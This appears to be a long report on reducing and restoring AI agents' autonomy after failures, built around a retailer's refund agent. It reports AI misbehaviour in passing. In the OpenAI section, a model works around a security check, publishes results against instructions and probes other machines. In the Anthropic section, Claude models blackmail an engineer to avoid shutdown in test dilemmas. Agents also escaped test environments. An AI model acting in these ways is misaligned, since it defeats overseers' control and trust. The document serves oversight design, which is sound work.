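Reviewing whole plans may hold people's attention better. If a lorry breaks down and 40 customers ask for their $8 delivery charge back, the agent could propose one rule for all 40. A clerk would think about whether the rule is fair, rather than click to approve each refund, and software would check that each payment follows it.

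The evidence for this is indirect. Users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% is not evidence that they catch more danger. A mistake in a plan also affects every case the plan covers. The retailer could try plans on groups of small, similar refunds first, and keep individual approval for large or permanent actions. Those actions need a separate queue, because a request to erase an order history is easy to miss among hundreds of routine refunds.

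Actions the agent cannot take need no reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but laborious to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. For a short rollback, blocking account edits may be simpler.

### Skills that fade

The people who take over may also have become worse at the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in factories and power plants. Automation takes away the routine work, but the operator must still step in when something goes wrong. By then the operator's skills have faded from disuse, and the unusual situation calls for someone more skilled and less busy than average.

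Understanding the situation also takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. In the refund agent's case, an incoming clerk would need at least a short note on what triggered the rollback, which types of request are affected and which mistakes to look for.

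Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The retailer will have the same problem when its original clerks leave. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely fail and so give their operators little practice.

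Some recent evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced the software. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The uncertainty range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

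Several things other than lost skill could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software's help, nearly doubled after it arrived, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent on the inspection.

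van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to others, which becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed without the tool. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with their letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

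A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

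The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is removed. If so, clerks would be at their weakest in the first days after a rollback, when the retailer most needs them. But the evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI.

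The retailer could guard against the risk by sending 20 requests a day to clerks without showing them the agent's draft. At six minutes each, these would take only two hours of work a day in total. The retailer could also compare the clerks' independent decisions with the agent's hidden drafts, which is better evidence than clerks' corrections of drafts they can already see.

### When everything falls back at once

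On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up the recall of its cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that had been in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

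KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Ordinary traffic also caused some of the stops. Even so, the shortage of help also affected city dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, including one with a 53-minute hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

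The cars handled most junctions well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It adds that the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. A check that takes staff little time with a few cars can overwhelm them when hundreds of cars need it in the same hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars.

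At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can be adequate on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times, but in a power cut they all run into the same trouble at once. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for remote staff who treat each car separately.

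Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Giving the cars more autonomy in an emergency may well be right when people can't keep up with the requests, but it relies on the cars handling dark junctions as well in the next blackout as they have before.

An office can have the same problem. Suppose the retailer runs five agents on one supplier's model and has a similar criterion for each. A model update would send all five to the approval phase on the same morning, and a pool of clerks large enough for one agent would be far too small. The retailer could update the agents one at a time and decide in advance which work can wait. If several companies rely on the same outsourcing firm for emergency clerks, each also needs to ask how many other clients the firm has promised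 the same clerks.

### A simpler controller as the fallback

In another engineering fallback, known as the Simplex architecture, a simple, well-understood program takes over from a complex one. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

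Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.
2. A simple check confirms that the result is in order.
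3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

The answer is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes. Controlling a machine is harder, because software often cannot check whether a command is the right one. A system that uses the Simplex design instead checks whether the machine would still be in a safe state after carrying out the command, and rejects the command if it might not be.

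Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and designed for that aircraft. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. The backup must also be protected from corruption by faults in the normal software, run in time, and work correctly despite those faults.

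For the refund agent, the simple component could be a short set of rules. It pays a refund automatically if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, the amount is under $100 and matches what the customer paid, and the money goes back to the original card. Everything else waits for a clerk. The rules must not rely on notes in the customer's account, because the agent can edit those. The agent must also not leave cases that neither the rules nor the clerks can handle, for example by promising customers special terms without recording them.

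Several recent designs apply this idea to AI. In *GURU* (2026), AI agents for engineering work propose actions, a rules engine decides whether to accept them, and the system falls back on validated conventional software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. The retailer's criteria rest on similar reasoning.

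The formal guarantees do not carry over automatically. The design is attractive because its safety argument depends on the checker, so engineers can replace the AI model without repeating the argument. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for replacing the model this way. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice for industrial plants, also separates the model from the checker and states that it does not inherit the guarantees. The retailer's rules can cap automatic refunds at $100, but they can't detect that a customer has returned a worn pair of shoes in place of a new one.

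### How many clerks

The retailer can work out its staffing before it grants any autonomy. Suppose a clerk does six hours of casework in an eight-hour shift, and needs two minutes to check the agent's draft or six minutes to handle a case from scratch. Suppose also that the simple rules can settle 60% of requests.

| Arrangement | Cases for people per day | Minutes per case | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
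| Unattended, with random audits | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval phase | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent suspended | 1,000 | 6 | 17 |
| Agent suspended, simple rules in use | 400 | 6 | 7 |

The rules make the biggest difference because they reduce the number of people needed to suspend the agent from 17 to one more than approval requires. Without the rules, a manager who has only six people will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

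Six clerks would have almost no spare capacity in the approval phase. If one is ill, the other five can check 900 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. If requests rise to 1,500 a day in January, the retailer will need nine clerks. Since clerks don't work at night, about 670 cases would be waiting at 9 a.m., and six clerks would catch up at around 4 p.m.

Clerks may lose attention before they run out of time. At two minutes a case, a clerk reaches the fiftieth after 100 minutes. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether a break restores reviewers' ability to detect errors, so the retailer should plant errors in both the morning and the afternoon to see whether its own clerks catch fewer later in the day.

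Keeping four extra clerks on duty every day takes nearly six full-time employees. Paying them just to wait for a rollback would cost far more than the power to revoke is worth in the original example, which is about $7,000 a month. The reserve clerks therefore need other work they can drop, such as answering questions about deliveries. Their usual manager has to agree to this beforehand, because deliveries may also be going wrong on the day the refund agent fails.

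### Half-finished work

Some refunds will be unfinished when a rollback happens. If the agent takes ten minutes over a case, including the wait for a customer's reply, it has about seven open at any time. Large refunds in the one-day hold, which the retailer's criteria already cover, are also unfinished, as are payments that the agent has sent but the bank has not confirmed.

The last group is the most dangerous, because a clerk who sees no confirmation may pay again. Each refund should therefore carry a unique reference from the start, so that the payment system rejects a second payment with that reference. For every open case, the clerk needs to see the last completed step and anything the agent has told the customer. If the agent has changed an account but not yet paid the refund, the clerk has to pay it or reverse the change, because leaving the case half finished may be worse than either.

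### A timed drill

The retailer can test all of this with a drill just before the unattended phase, after the reserve clerks have moved to their other work, and with another three months later. A drill at the end of the approval phase would show little, because the clerks would still be at their desks doing approvals. The duty staff should know that drills happen but not when.

1. Plant a stop signal, such as a test payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log, and start the clock.
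2. Record when the alarm goes off, when the restriction takes effect and when the last refund goes out under the old permission.
3. Try to make the agent pay a test refund without approval. Include payments already in the queue, automatic retries and any second copy of the agent.
4. Record when a clerk approves the first case and when all six clerks are at work.
5. Continue for a full day, with 50 planted errors spread across the shift, and count the cases still waiting at the end.

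Response time is measured from when the evidence first exists, because starting when someone reads the alarm would leave out any earlier delay. It ends when the agent tries to pay and cannot. A log entry recording that permission was withdrawn isn't enough, because a forgotten copy may still be running, as one was at OpenAI.

The retailer might set these limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Signal to effective restriction | 1 minute after the daily comparison of records |
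| First case approved by a clerk | 30 minutes, in working hours |
| All six clerks at work | 2 hours |
| Backlog | None by the end of the next working day |
| Planted errors found | At least 34 of 50 |

The first limit shows a weakness in the retailer's design. If software compares the agent's log with the bank's records only once a day, an unauthorised payment could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours, however quickly the restriction follows. Comparing the records every few minutes would probably help more than improving the response in any way.

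If the clerks find too few planted errors, the retailer should not move the agent to the unattended phase, even if the agent has a perfect record. The retailer could train the clerks, give them fewer cases each, or extend the simple rules, and then repeat the drill. A day in the approval phase costs about $333 in lost gains, so four drills a year would cost roughly $1,300, plus the cost of the clerks' missed regular work.

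## Restoring autonomy after a rollback

The day after a rollback, most people at the retailer will want the refund agent's autonomy back. Other departments have to do without the reserve clerks, customers wait longer for their money, and the retailer loses about $333 a day if the agent is sound. Under that pressure, people may accept a weak reason for lifting the restriction. The retailer should write the conditions for restoring autonomy together with the regression criteria, before it grants any.

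### What to settle in advance

Anyone at the retailer may temporarily reduce the agent's autonomy, but only the head of payment risk, or a deputy, should be able to restore it. In the design by Weber and Taneja, an agent that has lost a level in some skill must pass the complete promotion test again, and a person must record a new authorisation, even if the agent's figures have improved. According to *Making Agents More Consistent*, the person should approve a readable statement of exactly what will change. "Restore the agent" is too vague, because the retailer might want to let the agent issue small refunds again but still require approval for account edits.

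The conditions must also specify what engineers need to know about the cause. Better figures aren't enough, because a run of bad luck ends by itself. If a sound agent that averages four corrections a day has an unlucky day with 10, it can be expected to need about four the next day whatever the engineers do overnight, and any repair will seem to have worked. A stricter standard requires engineers to reproduce the fault with the old settings and show that the repair removes it on the same requests.

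An agent should usually regain autonomy in stages. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for online retail, can immediately remove all of an agent's autonomy but restores it one level at a time. Before each step up, it requires a sustained period of valid evidence, the removal of whatever blocked the agent, and a new check of the affected transactions. Staff in a hurry could easily skip the transaction check, but if the refund agent resumes work on accounts that still contain its old mistakes, it may treat those mistakes as correct.

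Refunds that were pending when the retailer restricted the agent shouldn't go out automatically when the retailer restores its autonomy. Each needs a complete new authorisation, as in Shajari's design.

### A worse agent, a changed task or a faulty criterion

An alarm can go off because the agent got worse, because its task changed, or because the criterion was wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes to a system's configuration, to how people use it, and to the standard for a correct answer. Each change can invalidate a different part of the original assessment.

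| Finding | Example at the retailer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | A new model overpays customers who complain loudly | Repair the agent or reinstall the old model |
| The task changed | Electronics rise from 10% to 30% of requests | Get evidence on the new mix, or restrict the part that changed |
| The criterion was wrong | Corrections come in pairs, but the threshold assumed they were independent | Correct the criterion and restore the former phase |

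If the agent got worse, reinstalling the old model has an advantage over repairing the new one, because a repaired model has no track record. The retailer's original 30,000 cases show how the old model performed, so they apply again if the tools and requests are still the same.

If the task has changed, there may be nothing to repair. In the electronics example, only the mix has changed, and the retailer has to decide whether it can accept a correction rate of 3%. If it can't, it can have clerks approve electronics and let the agent handle everything else as before, at a correction rate of 1.5%. It could also wait for the old mix to return, since the old evidence would apply again.

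The most convenient conclusion is that the criterion was faulty, because the agent regains autonomy soonest and nobody has to admit that it failed. That conclusion therefore needs the most independent check. Auditors could reread the cases that triggered the alarm without being told why. The retailer should also test the revised criterion on its old records, after adding enough errors to raise the correction rate to 5%. If the revised criterion misses that decline, the retailer has stopped the alarm without fixing the criterion.

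Two of these findings may be true at once, for example if a new model arrives in January. The retailer should then meet the conditions for both.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI rolled back and later restored one of its own systems in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July that year, describes the system as a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

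OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that judged single actions were poor at catching the pattern.

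OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model further. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training on this helped the model stay within them for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.
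- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

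The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI calls the set of situations small and gives no counts. If the set had contained 20 serious failures and the safeguards had caught them all, the safeguards could still miss up to 14% of such failures, at 95% confidence. The replays also don't reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay does not test whether the monitor would have caught the original misbehaviour.

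"Low severity" is also open to argument. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter other machines, including some that belonged to other employees. The retailer counts a mistaken $700 refund as a serious error even if a clerk cancels it in time. By that standard, the command that timed out should be rated by what it would have done.

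The weeks of limited use after the replay are probably better evidence, since they produced new situations. OpenAI has meanwhile adjusted the safeguards to interrupt less often. Each adjustment needs its own check because the replay tested an earlier version. A restoration also covers only the use that somebody examined. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were in hacking tests, and in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

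### When a repair fits only its own test

OpenAI says improving a model's scores on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. Researchers at Anthropic have described a repair that improved the test result without a matching improvement elsewhere.

Earlier Claude models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to stop this in Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged results from three scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of behaviour.

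| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on the separate audits. Training on advice to users, which looked much less like the test, matched the best test result with 1/28 of the material and did better on the audits. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The controlled experiments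 are stronger evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

This kind of repair can leave an operator worse off than no repair, because the problem remains but the test that used to reveal it now gives a good score.

The failures held back from training need to differ in structure from the training cases. Holding back a random share would not have exposed the weakness, because the training dilemmas resembled the test scenarios only in structure and the score still improved.

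Suppose the retailer's engineers instruct the refund agent to ignore angry language, and it now correctly handles all 40 complaints that led to the rollback. It might still overpay customers who flatter it or threaten to post a bad review. Someone outside the engineering team should write test cases that include flattery and threats, and test the repaired agent on them. If it fails and the engineers adjust it to pass those cases, the next test needs new ones.

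Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the fault is narrow, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's rules. Engineers need to know a fault's cause to tell whether it is narrow. The researchers considered whether the blackmail occurred because training had rewarded bad behaviour, because bad habits had spread from other training, or because safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

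The researchers now treat a repair as a series of experiments. They form a hypothesis about the cause, test it, look for a fix that also improves results on a separate evaluation, and then watch a full-scale training run for unexpected effects. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and they acknowledge that even the wider audits cover a limited set of failures.

### Cruise's unfinished return

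Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had to fix both its cars and its dealings with regulators. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the order resembled a return to a more supervised phase. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement but set no end date for the suspension. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and eventually paused its supervised and manual driving too.

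The cars' software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. This tests the repair on the collision that prompted it. Cruise had also spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions, but it did this to find out when the fault could recur. It updated its supervised cars first, so it could find problems while someone was behind the wheel.

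*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) identifies failures beyond collision classification. The Cruise car accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. After the other car threw her back into that lane, the Cruise car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately. It then stopped, but began to pull over a fraction of a second later, before remote staff could assess the situation. Better collision classification would correct only this last error. Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, despite warnings from earlier incidents.

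The disclosure failures needed a different remedy. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate and published its findings. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning, but its representatives relied on a video to reveal it, and connection problems interfered with the video. Cruise replaced several leaders and created the post of chief safety officer.

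Its return to driverless operation then went in stages:

- **April 2024.** People drove the cars in Phoenix to make maps, with the autonomous system switched off. Cruise (2024) also said that it was reassessing its safety target.
- **May 2024.** The cars drove themselves in Phoenix with a safety driver behind the wheel. Cruise (2024) said it would measure them against "predetermined safety benchmarks", but the announcement did not give the benchmarks.
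- **October 2024.** In some Houston tests the safety driver moved to the passenger seat and kept a control to stop the car, as reported by Mathews (2024), in *GM’s Cruise has removed humans from the driver’s seat*.
- **December 2024.** GM stopped funding the robotaxis. GM (2024) gave the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition as its reasons.

Cruise's staged return ended for commercial reasons before the company resumed its paid service, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It ended more than 13 months after the suspension, and Cruise was still losing $435 million a quarter in autumn 2024. An operator that can't afford a long period of supervised work will be tempted to shorten it.

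### How much old evidence counts

When Cruise resumed supervised driving, it cited more than 5 million driverless miles in support, all driven before the software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. With machine learning, engineers usually can't explain how a new version differs from the old one, so the old results are hard to reuse.

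Engineers often have some reason to think that a replacement system is better than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this situation in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the new version is certainly no worse, all those miles count as evidence of its safety too. If engineers are 99% confident that it is safer, the old miles can sometimes be enough without any new testing. But if they are only 80% confident, the new version may need significantly more testing than the old one did.

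The extra evidence doesn't help as one would expect because the calculation for the new version starts from a weaker assumption. The calculation for the old version starts with some confidence that its engineers met the safety goal, while the one for the new version starts only with confidence that it is better than the old one.

Old evidence may also lose value when only the conditions change. In a worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates that 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old conditions can replace about 120 in the new ones. The benefit levels off as old scenarios accumulate, so the retailer can't assume that 30,000 old cases would replace 3,600 new ones.

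The decision to restore autonomy should depend on the kinds of cases an agent has handled as well as the number. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, requires that agents be promoted on evidence from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. The retailer would learn little about how its agent handles January from thirty thousand ordinary refunds in June, so it should add January's hardest requests to the tests of a repaired agent.

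### Restoration conditions for the refund agent

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends deciding what difference in performance would justify more autonomy, then collecting enough cases to detect it. It criticises a published rule of thumb for giving an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, because no measurement supports the 95% figure. For the retailer, 95% approval would mean a 5% correction rate, which the retailer treats as unsound.

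The retailer wants to distinguish a correction rate of 2% from one of 3%. One week in the approval phase gives it 7,000 fresh cases, including a weekend. If it allows at most 167 corrections, an agent with a 2% rate will pass about 99% of the time and an agent with a 3% rate about once in 940 attempts, assuming independent cases. This limit is about 2.4%, stricter than the 2.8% that sets off the slow alarm, and the gap between them provides the hysteresis. The retailer must complete the week even if the first three days look good, since stopping early could let an agent pass by luck.

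Disputed charges alone produce only 350 cases a week. With a limit of 10 corrections, an agent that needs correction in 2% of cases would pass about 90% of the time, and one that needs it in 5% would pass less than 4% of the time. The retailer can restore autonomy for these cases within a week, but with a coarser test.

Checking for serious errors takes much longer. A repaired agent must handle 30,000 fresh cases without one, which takes 30 days with clerks checking every case. After a good first week in the approval phase, the agent can handle the remaining 23,000 cases in the review-afterwards phase, where clerks also check every case. Clerks still approve account edits there and can cancel large refunds during the one-day hold, so they can prevent both kinds of serious error.

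One serious error in this period extends the requirement to 47,000 cases. This second chance raises the probability of passing from 5% to about 8% for an agent at the permitted limit, and from 22% to about 37% for one that makes half as many serious errors. Many good agents will still have to wait longer, but they can keep paying refunds in the review-afterwards phase.

If investigators find no cause and change nothing, the retailer has to keep counting the old errors. Suppose the agent had 30,000 clean cases before promotion and then made two serious errors in 13,000 randomly audited cases. With two errors, it takes about 63,000 cases to support the original claim, so the agent needs 20,000 more without another serious error. This calculation assumes a constant error rate. If there is reason to think the rate rose, only the cases since the rise should count. Errors discovered late, for instance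 through a bank dispute six weeks after payment, count toward the period in which the agent made them.

| What the investigation finds | Where the agent re-enters | What it needs to return to unattended work |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion was wrong | Its former phase | Independent auditors agree, and the revised criterion detects a simulated decline |
| One type of request changed | Approval for that type, former phase for the rest | A week within the limit for that type; for disputed charges, 10 corrections in 350 cases |
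| The agent got worse, and the retailer reinstalled the old version | Approval | One week there and one in review afterwards, each with at most 167 corrections and no serious error |
| The agent got worse, and engineers repaired it | Approval | A good first week, success on new kinds of test case, and 30,000 fresh cases without a serious error, or 47,000 with one |
| No cause found after serious errors | Approval | A good first week and enough further clean cases to support the original claim, with the old errors included |
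| The agent got past its permissions | Suspension, then shadow | Engineers close the route and fail to find another, then the agent meets the conditions for a repaired one |
| Two repairs have failed | Shadow | The retailer treats it as a new agent |

The head of payment risk reviews the evidence every Friday and records a decision with reasons. Without a decision, the agent keeps its current level of autonomy.

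## What laboratories have promised and what laws require

The retailer wrote its own regression criteria and could delete them at any time. An auditor, insurer or company director judging such a plan needs to know whether anything would prevent that. The best evidence comes from AI laboratories, because some began publishing comparable rules in 2023 and have since had to apply them.

### Capability thresholds

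In September 2023 Anthropic published the first *frontier safety policy*, a developer's rules for preventing its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Early versions of Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't prepare them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

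Like a regression criterion, this pairs a threshold with a response, but the threshold is based on what a model could do, while the refund agent's criteria are mostly based on what the agent has done. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without ever having misbehaved. Developers also expect their models to cross these thresholds eventually, because each new model is usually more capable than the last.

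The biggest practical difference is the fallback. Clerks can take over the same day the refund agent crosses a limit, but the safeguards needed when a model crosses a capability threshold may not exist yet, and nobody can say how long a halt would last.

A laboratory needs both kinds of rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not run on Astra, the unreleased model whose hacking ability OpenAI later judged might be critical. A rule about Astra's capability would therefore not have stopped them from breaking out of their test environment in July.

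### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the commitment to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but stronger protection against theft by governments, for example, is now only a recommendation.

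The policy's main argument is that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

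Another reason, more important for anyone writing criteria, is that Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

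Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from being candid, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying oneself to the mast. Ulysses did this because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. People usually write rules in advance for the same reason, because they expect to be tempted to act differently later.

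In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk attracts less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

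They also point out that the promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic still says it will delay development as needed in two cases. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The second is if all competitors that will soon match it can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Outsiders would have even less information, so a breach would be hard to prove. In April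 Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to do so.

### A threshold met by forecast

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in one year that would have taken two at the earlier pace, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the speedup.

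In a 10 November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The evidence put Anthropic close to the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private risk report for August. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

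Counting forecasts has an advantage because measured progress reflects research that is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. The retailer's rule about new models similarly sends the agent back to the approval phase before anyone has seen a mistake. But anyone can check whether a supplier has changed a model, while Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private, so outsiders can read its decision but can't test it.

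The threshold triggers work on safety but does not require a halt. Anthropic's policy lists these plans:

- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and misconduct, by people or by AI systems
- pursue unusually ambitious security research
- assess the models' alignment systematically
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
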